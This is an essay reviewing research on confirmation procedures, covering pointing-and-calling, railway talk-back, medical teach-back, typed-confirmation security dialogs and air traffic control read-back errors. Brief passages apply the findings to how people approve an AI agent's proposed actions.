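The one field trial in this literature measured how often people used the procedure, not how many errors it prevented. Hamaguchi (2024), in *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, studied construction sites in Osaka and Fukushima, where every worker he surveyed knew of pointing-and-calling and about 70% had been trained in it. In Osaka, he watched 70 tasks that called for the procedure between 9:30 a.m. and 3 p.m., and nobody used it in any of them.

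Hamaguchi then trained the workers again and taught their managers to praise people who pointed and called and to scold those who did not. In Osaka he also visited the site to observe and coach. About six weeks after the training, workers there pointed and called for about 90% of the tasks he observed. Two weeks after the trial ended, when he watched from a nearby pavement, the figure had fallen to about 60%. The workers' questionnaire answers showed no significant change at any site. A second trial, which relied on praise from foremen, also produced no significant change. When he asked people why they did not point and call, they mentioned embarrassment less often than nobody around them doing it, being in a hurry, or the job taking only a moment.

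## Experiments comparing repeated words with restated meaning

In the experiments on pointing-and-calling, people named something they could see. Train crews, pilots and patients also have to confirm what they are told. They can repeat the words, as in a read-back, or explain the message in their own words, which health workers call teach-back. Repeating the words is quicker and shows that the receiver heard them, but explaining the message may reveal that the receiver misunderstood it.

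### Talk-back and confirmation-talk

Japanese railways use two methods of confirming spoken messages. In talk-back (*fukusho*), the receiver repeats the message. In confirmation-talk (*kakunin kaiwa*), both people check the content with each other as they talk, according to a 2024 safety newsletter from Kyoto University Hospital. For example, a conductor told to "hold the next train" could repeat the phrase perfectly without knowing whether it meant the train now arriving or the one behind it. In confirmation-talk, she could ask the dispatcher which train to hold.

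Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues at RTRI (2019) tested both methods and report in *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk* that each halved the rate of communication errors. The figure is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the kinds of error that remained. The two methods may have prevented the same errors, or talk-back may have caught mishearings while confirmation-talk caught misunderstandings.

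Takayasu, Shimazaki and Ishida (2017), in *Communication errors of railroad company employees caused by the mutual operation service*, studied train services that run across several companies' networks. They found that the companies used different terms for the same things. In a simulation, employees gave more correct answers when they confirmed the message through conversation ("confirmation-talk") than when they only repeated it. Repetition works worst when terms differ, because a driver can repeat another company's term without knowing what it means.

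Railway staff probably need both methods. In *Learning Method of Communication Error Prevention*, Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) used accident reports and staff experience to model how communication errors arise on railways. They then designed training in talk-back, confirmation-talk and spotting ambiguous expressions, and report that experiments confirmed it was effective. Spotting ambiguity matters because the conductor will only ask which train to hold if she notices that there are two possibilities.

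### What repeating costs the receiver

A series of experiments on navigation commands found that repeating an instruction often made people worse at carrying it out.

Healy and Schneider ran the first of these experiments with Barshi and describe it in *Comprehension of Navigation Directions* (2000). On a computer screen, 48 college students saw four grids of 16 squares, stacked to represent a three-dimensional space. They received messages of one to six commands, such as "turn left two squares" or "climb down one level", and had to click the right squares in the right order. Half of the students heard the messages and half read them. Within each half, some repeated the message aloud before clicking and the others clicked without repeating it.

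The students who read back the commands were less accurate on average. Repeating did not reduce accuracy for messages of one or two commands, but it did for messages of three to six. It reduced accuracy most when the commands were wordy, such as "turn left two squares" instead of "left two", although the extra words made little difference overall.

Healy and Schneider attribute this to output interference, in which speaking disrupts memory for the instructions. A student may forget the fifth command while saying the first two. Students who read the messages, and so also had to turn print into speech, did worse with read-back at every message length, while those who heard them did worse only with four or more commands.

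Healy, Schneider and Barshi (2004), in *Effects of Instruction Modality and Readback on Accuracy in Following Navigation Commands*, report three experiments with the same general result. They also let some people repeat a shortened form of the message. People who read the commands did better when they repeated the short form rather than the full one, but people who heard them did not. The researchers think shortening a written message made people scan it more effectively.

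This seems to contradict the production effect, in which people remember words better after reading them aloud. But experiments on that effect mostly tested whether people could later recognise or recall separate words. The navigation task required people to keep a whole sequence in order and use it immediately, and one wrong move made the answer wrong.

The experiments measured only what repetition does to the receiver's memory, so they do not show that pilots should stop reading back. A computer played or displayed the messages, so students who repeated them had the drawback of repeating without anyone to correct their mistakes. Pilots can also write a clearance down. Healy and Schneider advise controllers to put fewer commands in each message, which makes sense because accuracy across all the students fell most sharply between three commands and four.

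### Repeating correctly and misunderstanding

A correct repetition can contribute to a misunderstanding. *Clear and concise comms*, from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), dramatises an exchange between a signaller and a train driver who wants to get down and inspect his train. The driver asks for two tracks to be blocked, and the signaller repeats the request, then says he has to make sure the area is clear and will call back. The driver thanks him and leaves the cab without waiting for the call. An express comes through on the next line, and the driver has to dive under a wagon for shelter.

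Every word of the request got through, but the driver thought the tracks were blocked and the signaller thought the driver was waiting for his call. If the signaller had asked the driver what he was going to do next, the answer would have exposed the mistake.

Patients can make the same sort of mistake with simple instructions. *Tool: Teach-Back*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a home nurse showing a patient and a relative how to care for a wound. Preparing for the wound care might include taking pain medicine 30 minutes beforehand.

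The nurse might say, "Take the painkiller thirty minutes before you change the dressing." The patient repeats, "Thirty minutes before I change the dressing." The number and the order are right, so the nurse has nothing to correct. She then says she wants to be sure she has explained it properly, and asks what the patient will do that evening. The patient says she will take the tablet at seven, peel off the old dressing, wash the wound, and put the new dressing on at half past.

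The patient thinks changing the dressing means putting on the new one, so she would take off the old one, the most painful part, before the tablet has had time to work. The nurse explains that the patient must wait half an hour before touching the old dressing, and asks her to describe the evening's steps again. Asking "Does that make sense?" would not have helped, because the instruction already made sense to her. In a talk called *Does that make sense?*, Coleman (2026) argues that relying on patients to say whether they understand undermines the quality and safety of care.

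*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a "framing statement" like the nurse's remark about her own explanation. This puts the focus on communication and may spare the patient some embarrassment. The nurse then keeps explaining and asking until the patient has understood.

### Trials of teach-back

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010), the multicentre trial of this idea in surgery, found a small benefit. The trial enrolled 575 patients who were due for planned operations at seven US veterans' hospitals, all of which used the same computer program to guide the consent discussion. The researchers randomly assigned patients to the standard program or to one with an added "repeat back" step. Despite its name, this step was a teach-back, in which staff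 asked patients to repeat the key elements in their own words (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*).

Patients in the repeat-back group scored an average of 71.4% on a questionnaire about their operation, compared with 68.2% in the standard group. The difference was statistically significant, but it would mean less than one extra correct answer on a 20-question test. The gain was largest among patients having a neck artery cleared, who averaged 73.4% with repeat-back and 67.7% without it. Staff spent 2.6 minutes longer on each repeat-back discussion and were neutral to slightly favourable about the method.

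An extra 2.6 minutes is a short time to add before an operation, though patients still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. It is unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from patients putting things in their own words and how much came from the longer conversation.

Reviews of teach-back have become more cautious. *Teach-back*, a systematic review from 2020, reported positive results in 95% of the studies it covered and called the method's effectiveness "overwhelming". But most of those studies compared teach-back with general education, and most measured learning immediately afterwards, when a patient who has just explained something aloud ought to do well.

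*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) includes only randomised trials, nine in all, with 1,299 participants. The best results were for giving children liquid medicine. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 47.8% of caregivers who received standard counselling got a daily medicine wrong by more than 20% of the dose, compared with 5.4% of those whose counselling included teach-back. In a 2024 trial by Carroll and colleagues, 54.2% of caregivers in the standard group made some dosing error at home, compared with 30.4% in the teach-back group.

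These differences are large, but teach-back was only one part of what the families received. Yin and colleagues also gave them plain-language instructions with pictures, a demonstration of the dose and a standard measuring device. A marked syringe might prevent many errors even without an explanation. Şenol and colleagues therefore do not credit teach-back alone. They rate the evidence that the combined interventions make dosing safer as moderate because of the risk of bias in the trials.

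One of the nine trials isolated teach-back. Chen and colleagues (2018) showed 85 caregivers visual aids about how much fluoride toothpaste to use for a young child, and about half also did a teach-back. That half came slightly closer to the ideal amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial was small, and the visual aids may already have made the right amount clear.

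The evidence from adults is also mixed. Şenol and colleagues describe a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, who found no consistent effect on knowledge. Patients did become more confident and better at following health advice, but this evidence was of low or very low certainty. Part of the inconsistency may come from how staff carry out teach-back. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) found only five studies that clearly described how staff had prepared for it.

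Average knowledge scores may also understate the benefit of teach-back. It is meant to find patients who have misunderstood, and if nine out of ten already understand an instruction, correcting the tenth hardly changes the average. Counting the misunderstandings that staff found and corrected would be a more direct measure. These trials also don't compare teach-back with word-for-word repetition, since the other groups received ordinary counselling, visual aids or multimedia lessons. The railway simulation by Takayasu and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison, although confirmation-talk is not quite the same as teach-back.

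### Rules that allow paraphrase

Some safety rules describe the receiver's answer as a repetition, while others allow or ask for a paraphrase. In Sydney Trains' *NPR 721 Spoken and written communication* (2025), the standard phrase "I read back" means that the speaker will repeat all or part of the other person's statement.

Under the reliability standard COM-002-4, electric-grid operators in North America who receive a spoken operating instruction must either repeat it, "not necessarily verbatim", and have the sender confirm that the response is correct, or ask for the instruction again. The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear facilities, asks the receiver in its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) to paraphrase the message so that the sender can tell whether the receiver has understood it, but to repeat any information about equipment exactly.

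The argument against paraphrase is that it loses exact details. A grid operator who hears "Open breaker four-one-two" and answers "I'll cut off the east line" has shown that he understands the purpose, which repeating the words would not show. But he has not confirmed the breaker number, and he could still open breaker 421. Paraphrase also makes the sender's job harder. To check a repeated number, she only has to notice a difference in sound, but to check a paraphrase, she has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. If she is busy, she may accept a paraphrase that is slightly wrong.

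The Department of Energy's compromise deals with both problems but makes the answer longer. Healy and Schneider's results suggest that a longer answer could make the receiver forget part of the instruction, so the compromise should work best when each message contains only one or two actions.

### Checking without seeing the first answer

Repetition and paraphrase both rely on the original message. If the dispatcher names the wrong train, the conductor can repeat the instruction, explain it sensibly and still hold the wrong train. To catch that mistake, someone has to work out which train to hold without relying on what the dispatcher said.

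Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, tested how much this independence matters in a visual task. Students searched 12 screens, each showing 160 Japanese characters, for four target characters and clicked on every instance they found. Six of the screens contained 12 targets each, mixed in with lookalikes and other characters. Some students went through all the screens twice. Others worked in pairs, with one student checking after the other, and a comparison group checked only once. During the second check, the characters already clicked stayed red for some students, while the software turned them back to black for others.

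The 183 students in the analysis missed fewer targets with every kind of double check than with a single check. Students who checked twice by themselves missed significantly fewer targets when they could not see their earlier clicks, and then did about as well as pairs. When their clicks stayed visible, they finished the second check faster than the comparison group finished its only check, perhaps because they felt sure of their first answers. Hiding the clicks had a clear benefit only for students checking their own work, not for pairs.

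Masuda and colleagues could not say why the visible marks did harm. The marks may have encouraged people to make less effort, or drawn the eye to characters that somebody had already found. The researchers also note that independent checks would take longer and would require railway mechanics either to wipe off the chalk marks that show which bolts a colleague has inspected, or to fill in separate forms and then compare them.

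Adding more checkers does not make up for a lack of independence between them. Masuda and colleagues describe a study by Shimakura and Tanaka (2003) in which several people checked the same envelopes for misprints. Groups of three or more caught a smaller share of the misprints than pairs did. In a bottle-sorting task where each person checked something different, such as the label or the size, more checkers caught more errors.

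Searching for characters is very different from listening to an instruction, but a read-back resembles a second check done with the red marks still visible, because the receiver already has the sender's answer. An approver's restatement of an AI agent's proposed action also resembles such a check if the approver bases it on the agent's own description.

### Matching the check to the error

The best form of confirmation depends on which mistake is most likely. For example, a parent who has to give a child 5 millilitres of medicine twice a day might mishear "five" as "fifteen". If that is the main danger, she should repeat the number to somebody who knows the right one. Restating the instruction in her own words would be no better, and saying "a small spoonful" would be worse because it leaves out the number.

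She may instead have heard everything correctly but think that "twice a day" allows both doses at breakfast. Repeating the phrase would hide that mistake, so the nurse should ask when she plans to give each dose. If the difficulty is measuring 5 millilitres, watching her fill the syringe is better than having her repeat or explain the instruction. Several of the trials therefore added a demonstration, or "show-back", to the teach-back.

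None of this will help if the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, because the parent would correctly repeat, explain and measure that wrong dose. A pharmacist could catch the error by working out the dose from the child's weight before looking at the prescription.

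## Experiments on software warnings that require typing or tracing

Software can also require a kind of read-back. For example, an installer may keep its "Install" button disabled until the user types the name of the company that published the program. Researchers have tested such requirements on thousands of people. These experiments are closer to approving an action on a screen than any others in which people must repeat something before they act.

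### Why people stop reading warnings

A dialog is a window that interrupts a computer user to ask for a decision. Most dialogs are harmless, and people who see the same one often enough stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. The user wants to get back to work, and one button always lets her. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that people may choose that button every time, especially if they don't understand the risk. Experts dismiss warnings too, because they understand them and find them unimportant.

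Habituation may begin before a person decides anything. In 2025, Burleson reported on electrical recordings of people's brains during a task with a recurring distraction. Over the session, their brain rhythms gradually became tuned to when they expected the distraction, which suggests that the brain learns to predict an interruption and turn attention away from it. Unlike a distraction, a warning is occasionally important, but a user who has seen 200 harmless ones has had little reason to learn the difference. She may even ignore a new warning if it looks like the notifications she dismisses all day.

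### Retyping a publisher's name

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested 12 versions of an installation dialog on people who did not know the experiment was about security. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, where a message told visitors they needed a newer version of Microsoft's Silverlight software. A dialog that looked as if it came from Windows then appeared, naming the publisher as "Microsoft" for half of the groups and as the misspelled "Miicr0s0ft" for the other half.

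Of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog, 87 saw a plain version with a fake publisher name, and 53 of them (61%) chose to install the software. Of the 96 who had to retype the fake name first, 31 (32%) installed it. Typing made little difference when the publisher was the real Microsoft, as 60% of those who had to type the name installed the software, compared with 63% of those who saw the plain dialog.

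Another version made people trace the publisher's name with the mouse. A similar share, 31 out of 86 (36%), installed the fake software, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people who also turned down the genuine software. In a version where a yellow highlight moved across to the publisher's name and the user could not install anything for five seconds, 30 out of 96 people (31%) installed the fake software, so on a first encounter a short wait with a highlight worked as well as typing. A small pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and click "OK" hardly helped, as 53 out of 97 (55%) still installed the software.

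Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 later picked the name from a list, compared with nine of the 53 who installed it from the plain dialog. Typing had made a larger share of people notice the name, but these 23 still installed the software. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other eight of the 31 could not identify the fake name afterwards, so copying a name letter by letter does not guarantee that a person takes it in.

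In a second experiment, 573 people saw a dialog in which a game asked for permission to use something on the computer. When the game asked for access to all their files, 41 of the 81 people who saw the plain dialog allowed it, compared with two of the 28 who had to type out the permission. But typing also discouraged people from granting a harmless request to store a website cookie. Of those who had to type, 23% allowed it, compared with 57% of those who saw the plain dialog. The groups were small, and much of the apparent gain in safety could have come from people giving up on a tedious dialog.

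### Twenty dialogs later

Each person in those experiments saw one warning. To study repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 other people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. A status line at first counted the dialogs, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. About 73% of those who had to type out the status line pressed "No" the first time they could, compared with 14% of those who saw a plain dialog. But everyone had already seen the dialog repeatedly before the change, so the researchers could not tell how much attention people had lost.

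Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different amounts of practice, as they explain in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). The full results are in Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014). In all, 2,567 people finished. The table shows how many followed the new instruction the first time it appeared (calculated from the counts in the thesis) and the median time people spent on the twentieth dialog.

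| Before pressing "Yes" | After 1 dialog | After 20 dialogs | After 150 seconds of dialogs | Time on the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 21% | 7% | 1.2 seconds |
| Nothing, but the text is yellow on black | 51% | 14% | 12% | 1.0 seconds |
| Wait while a highlight moves to the text | 83% | 60% | 44% | 6.8 seconds |
| Wait while the text gradually appears | 77% | 55% | 56% | 7.0 seconds |
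| Trace the text with the mouse | 58% | 55% | 59% | 3.9 seconds |
| Type the text | 71% | 87% | 87% | 12.9 seconds |

Waiting worked best at first but lost much of its effect within 20 dialogs, perhaps because the animations were no longer new. Tracing and typing did not lose their effect. One idea is that pointing-and-calling works by making people pause. A pause seems to lose its effect sooner when people are free to look elsewhere than when they have to trace or type the text.

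The rise for typing, from 71% to 87%, is suspicious because practice should not make people more attentive. Bravo-Lillo suggests that people became keener to finish early as they grew tired of typing. Someone fed up with a dialog has good reason to look for a way out, and in this experiment the way out was also the right answer. A tired person at work might instead want to approve the dialog to get rid of it.

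The text also changed with each dialog, because the status line alternated between two wordings and included a rising count written out in words. Nobody could have typed it from habit, and anyone typing out an instruction to press "No" would find that instruction hard to miss. The experiment does not show what would happen if people typed the same company's name every day for a year.

People took 57 seconds to complete their first typing dialog, including the time to work out what to do, and 39 seconds to complete their first tracing dialog. By the twentieth dialog, typing still took about 11 times as long as clicking through the plain one. At those speeds, a hundred typed confirmations would take more than 21 minutes, compared with two minutes for a hundred clicks.

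### Typing a name before deleting something

Services that store code and data often use the same method for deletions. To delete a repository, which holds a project's files and their history, a programmer may have to type its name. Other services require a fixed word, such as "delete".

Suppose she means to delete "billing-test" but has opened the page for "billing-live" by mistake. The check catches this only if she types the name she has in mind, which won't match the repository's. If she copies the name displayed above the box, it will match and she will delete the wrong repository. Most such dialogs print the name right where she has to type it. Leaving it out would make the check stronger, although people would more often have to go back and look it up.

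Copying and pasting makes this worse, because a pasted name always matches, even if the user hasn't read it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting in their dialogs for this reason. If a service allows pasting, users can replace the typing with a few extra clicks, and the "OK" pop-up in that study suggests that extra clicks do little.

Someone who has typed a fixed word such as "delete" hundreds of times can do it without thinking about what she is deleting, and the software will accept it every time. If she had to type a name instead, one typed out of habit would be wrong on a different page, and the software would reject it.

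The experiments on warnings did not involve deleting anything, so they can't show how many wrong deletions typed confirmation prevents. A hosting company could find out by randomly assigning users to confirm repository deletions by either typing or clicking, then counting how many in each group asked to have a deleted repository restored.

### Dialogs that change and answers that someone checks

Another way to fight habit is to vary the dialog. CIO (2017) reports that Anthony Vance, a Brigham Young University professor who studies security alerts, found that small but noticeable changes make the alerts harder to ignore.

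In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested a modified email program that asked questions before opening a risky attachment, such as whether the user knew the sender. Depending on the answers, the program opened the attachment or suggested something safer. The weakness is that users who want to see the attachment can lie to get it open.

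The researchers tried two remedies. Polymorphic dialogs list their options in a different order each time and delay the final "open" option, so that people can't click in the usual place without reading. Audited dialogs also warn users that an auditor may see their answers and can lock them out of their email for unjustified answers.

*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, a thesis by Villamarín Salomón (2009), gives details of what appear to be the same experiments. Participants played an office worker with ten unread emails, each with a Word document attached. They needed two of the documents for the job, and the other eight were unjustified risks. Thirteen people opened 79% of the risky attachments with the ordinary email program, which gave no warning, and 52% with the polymorphic dialogs. They opened almost all the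 documents they needed in both cases, and took no longer over the work with the dialogs.

In a separate group of seven people, audited dialogs reduced the share of risky attachments opened from 66% to 27%. The penalties began with a three-minute lockout and rose to a six-minute lockout plus a dollar off the participant's pay. Participants gave the program an average of 1.9 out of 5 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend, and some thought the penalties were unfair. A version that rewarded safe choices with praise and prizes did significantly better than the penalties, though Villamarín Salomón had tested it in another experiment with a different mix of emails.

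These experiments probably overstate the benefit. Villamarín Salomón kept only people who had opened at least half of the risky attachments in the first round, and some of them would probably have done better in the second round anyway. The ordinary program always came first and had no warning, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the changing layout and how much from the questions. The penalties also arrived seven seconds after each mistake, because the software already knew which attachments were risky. An office might take months to discover a bad decision, or never discover it. Villamarín Salomón suggests that auditors could send staff harmless test messages, which would give quick feedback and show how often people were answering without thinking.

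### How far an agent's permission prompt resembles a warning

A permission prompt from an AI agent is much like a security warning. Both interrupt a task the person wants to finish, are usually harmless, and can be dismissed with one button. People who approve many such prompts are therefore likely to become habituated to them.

The typing experiments involved an easier problem than approving an agent's commands, though. All the evidence of danger was in one short field, and people already knew how to spell "Microsoft". A command that deletes a folder can be spelled correctly and still be unsafe, depending on what is in the folder and whether there is a backup. Typing the folder's name would make the approver look at it, but she would not learn either of those things from it.

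Long prompts can also hide important information. In an experiment with 1,264 people, Bravo-Lillo added relevant-looking but unimportant text to a plain installation dialog. Up to a point, the longer text led more people to install the suspicious software, and so did moving the key advice from the beginning to the end. Having to retype a whole command could hide the dangerous part in the same way, so it would make more sense for the approver to type only the most important part, such as the database name. Someone would have to decide in advance which part that was.

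A stricter rule would make the approver commit to an answer before seeing the agent's. For example, she could list the files she expects the agent to change, and the software could highlight any others in its proposal. This would resemble the double check that Masuda and colleagues tested with the first answers hidden. It would also avoid the flaw in the deletion dialogs, because she could not copy her answer from the screen. But she would have to know the project well enough to predict the changes, and people often use an agent because they lack that knowledge.

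## Recordings of pilots and controllers: wrong read-backs and missed corrections

Air traffic control facilities record their radio traffic, so researchers can count how often working pilots repeat a clearance wrongly and how often controllers correct them. These pilots and controllers did read-backs as a regular part of their jobs, while most of the experiments on repeating and typing used students or online workers who had only just learned the task.

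In the 1990s the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, analysed recordings for the FAA from four kinds of air traffic control. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered the centres that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered the controllers who clear aircraft to take off and land. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which handles arrivals and departures in the airspace around large airports. The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* covered the controllers who direct taxiing aircraft.

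### How to count an error on tape

In the first three studies, former controllers and pilots listened to separate hours of tape from busy and moderately busy periods. They left out greetings, requests for information and similar talk, and kept the messages that gave a pilot an instruction or other important information. They compared each of these messages with the pilot's answer. If the pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said, they counted a read-back error. If the controller did not correct it, they also counted a hearback error.

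The analysts also counted the items of information in each message. In the tower study, "cleared to land runway two niner" contained two items. Adding "left" made it three, because the pilot could land on the parallel runway by mistake. Call signs did not count. Cardosi concedes that any such scheme is arbitrary, and the rules differed slightly between studies. For example, a heading was one item in the en route study and two in the approach study.

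### Fewer than one message in a hundred

The table gives the results for each type of control. The error rates are calculated from the counts, except for ground control.

| Type of control | Hours of tape | Messages | Wrong read-backs | Share of messages | Errors corrected by controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 0.76% | 89% |
| Approach | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 0.86% | 60% |
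| Tower | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 0.23% | 63% |
| Ground | Over 48 | – | – | Under 1% | 50% |

These rates are low, but pilots and controllers talk a lot on the radio. On an approach frequency, a pilot made an error about every 36 minutes, and one went uncorrected about every 90 minutes. En route controllers missed only three errors in 47 hours.

En route controllers corrected 24 of 27 errors and approach controllers corrected 49 of 81, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Approach controllers issued almost 200 of these messages an hour and en route controllers about 76, so approach controllers may have had less time to listen. The tower figure is based on only 19 errors and could easily have been quite different.

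Another reason for the low error rate in the towers is that pilots often did not read back the whole message. In the FAA tower study, pilots gave a full read-back to 28% of messages and a partial one to 37%. They answered 27% with something like "roger" and 7% with a click of the microphone button. A pilot who misunderstood a message and only clicked the button would not have been counted as making an error, because there was no read-back to check. By comparison, en route pilots gave a full read-back 71% of the time.

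More recent en route figures are similar to the earlier ones. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of tape from June 2016. Pilots made nine errors in response to 1,169 clearances and instructions (0.77%), and controllers missed two of them.

### Why other researchers counted 6% and 71%

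For *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (2006), Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix analysed about 50 hours of peak-time recordings from five of the busiest US approach control facilities. They found errors in 6.2% of read-backs, about seven times the rate in the 1996 approach study.

Most of the difference seems to come from their stricter definition. If a controller said "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answered "two one zero", they counted an error, because the pilot had left out the word that marks the number as a heading. Omissions made up 64% of the errors. Under a more lenient rule that allowed some shortened numbers and missing words, the rate fell to 1.3%. Pilots substituted a wrong number 128 times in 11,159 responses, or 1.1%, close to the result ten years earlier.

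The rules have an even larger effect in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), which covers 51 hours of recordings from five en route centres. By its definition, about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty. Of all responses, 67.4% only left something out, and another 4.0% contained wrong or transposed information, usually along with an omission.

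A different paper from 2017 cites an approach-control study, probably the 2006 one, in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers left 92% of those uncorrected. Together, these figures would mean that about 5.5% of read-backs, or one in 18, contained an uncorrected error. The 1996 study found 32 uncorrected errors in 9,409 messages, or about one in 294.

These figures are not comparable. A controller who has just assigned a heading and hears "two one zero" knows what the pilot means and has little reason to take up time on a busy frequency with a correction. If most errors are of this kind, most will go uncorrected. Under the lenient rule, even controllers who missed every error would have let through only 1.3%.

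There is a reason for the strict rule, though. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, by Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), includes an incident report from a controller who was handling more than 17 aircraft. He told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot answered that he was leaving 310 for 270. The controller thought both numbers were headings, but the pilot had taken 270 as an altitude and was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000. The aircraft lost its required separation from other traffic. Saying "heading" or "descending" in the read-back would have exposed the mistake.

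### Long messages and the items that go wrong

Pilots make more errors when a message contains more items. On the en route tapes, they made errors in response to 0.4% of one-item clearances, 0.7% of those with three items and 1.4% of those with four. Clearances with five or more items made up 4% of the total but led to 26% of the errors. In the approach study, the error rate rose from 0.7% for one item to 3.6% for five. It then dropped to 0.7% for six items, but this drop means little because the six-item figure is based on only two errors.

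Some of this increase is unavoidable, because a longer message has more items to get wrong. If pilots had a 0.7% chance of error on every item, they would make an error on about 3.5% of five-item messages, almost exactly what Cardosi and colleagues found. Splitting those messages in two would then produce just as many errors in total. Splitting helps only if pilots make more errors per item when they have more items to remember.

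In the 2006 study, this seems to happen at around four topics, such as a heading, a speed, an altitude and a route. Under the study's strict rules, Prinzo and colleagues found errors in 3.8% of read-backs with one topic, 6.1% with two, 8.5% with three and 25.7% with four. Healy and Schneider's students also lost accuracy most sharply between three and four commands. In 2009, Prinzo and colleagues recommended a limit of three topics per message.

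Length mattered less when pilots knew what to expect. Pilots read back at least part of 80% of the tower messages with nine or more items, and made no errors. The FAA study suggests that pilots were ready for these messages because they knew the airport and its standard procedures or had heard the controller give similar instructions to others.

Approach pilots made mistakes in 1.1% of the radio frequencies they read back, 1% of speeds, 0.8% of headings and 0.4% of altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues think pilots put more effort into remembering an altitude or heading, since a pilot with the wrong frequency can usually go back and ask. In the towers, seven of the 19 errors involved taxi instructions, and another four or five involved confusing the left and right runways of the same number.

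Controllers also caught some types of error more often than others. In the approach study, they missed three of the 14 altitude errors and five of the 21 frequency errors, but 16 of the 29 heading errors. Wrong headings made up half of all the errors they missed. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that errors in frequencies and altitudes may be easier to catch because a controller assigns the same few repeatedly. A heading can be almost any multiple of ten, so a wrong one does not sound odd.

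### Similar call signs, fast speech and busy controllers

The tapes contain so few errors that it is hard to tell what caused them, and they don't show what else the controller was doing. To look for causes, Cardosi and colleagues examined 386 reports that pilots and controllers had submitted to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1991 and 1996, usually about their own mistakes.

The reports are a biased sample, because people rarely report an error that somebody corrected at once. They can show how errors happen but not how often. For example, 47% of the uncorrected read-back errors in the reports involved altitudes, the item that pilots on the tapes were least likely to get wrong. Flying at the wrong altitude has consequences, so people report it.

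Similar call signs were the most common cause, mentioned in 15% of reports. If flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline are on one frequency, each may answer for the other, and the controller may not notice who is speaking. On the tower tapes, one of two flights with these numbers accepted the other's clearance to land, but the flight it was meant for landed without incident. Similar call signs played a part in 54% of the 68 reports in which a pilot took another aircraft's clearance. The controller had warned the pilots about similar call signs in only one of the 56 reports that involved them.

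Controllers often do not correct a wrong call sign. In the approach study, pilots answered 79 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and controllers left 53% of these uncorrected. None of them led to a problem, because the controller could usually recognise the pilot's voice and see the aircraft's position.

The best evidence on speech rate comes from a laboratory experiment by Judith Bürki-Cohen, which Cardosi and colleagues describe. The same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. Pilots read back incorrectly, or asked to hear again, 5% of the instructions at 156 words a minute and 12% at 210. Controllers who speak faster to save time may therefore lose some of that time repeating instructions.

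There is less evidence on accent. On the approach tapes, a German pilot asked for a heading again, and the controller repeated the radio frequency instead. After asking him to speak slowly, the pilot read back part of the frequency as the heading, and the controller then cleared up the confusion. The Volpe Center advises controllers to leave short pauses between words for foreign pilots. It also warns that saying "seventeen" instead of "one seven" could confuse pilots whose own language groups numbers differently. This is a drawback of the FAA rule that lets a controller restate an altitude as "eleven thousand".

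Reporters blamed the controller's workload in 11% of cases. One controller missed a wrong read-back because he was briefing his replacement while a supervisor told him about a change of runways or routes. Workload also affects whether pilots read back at all. Lennertz and colleagues note that a crowded frequency discourages them from doing so. On the Kansas City tapes, somebody was speaking 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour.

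### Hearing the expected answer

Expectation bias, the tendency to hear what one expects, affects both pilots and controllers. In one of the incident reports, a crew asked to fly directly to a navigation beacon. The controller answered "unable", but the captain heard "when able", which would have approved the request. The first officer replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the mistake. Among the reported errors with no read-back, 29% involved a pilot who had heard what he expected. Many of these pilots felt so sure of what they had heard that they did not think a read-back was necessary.

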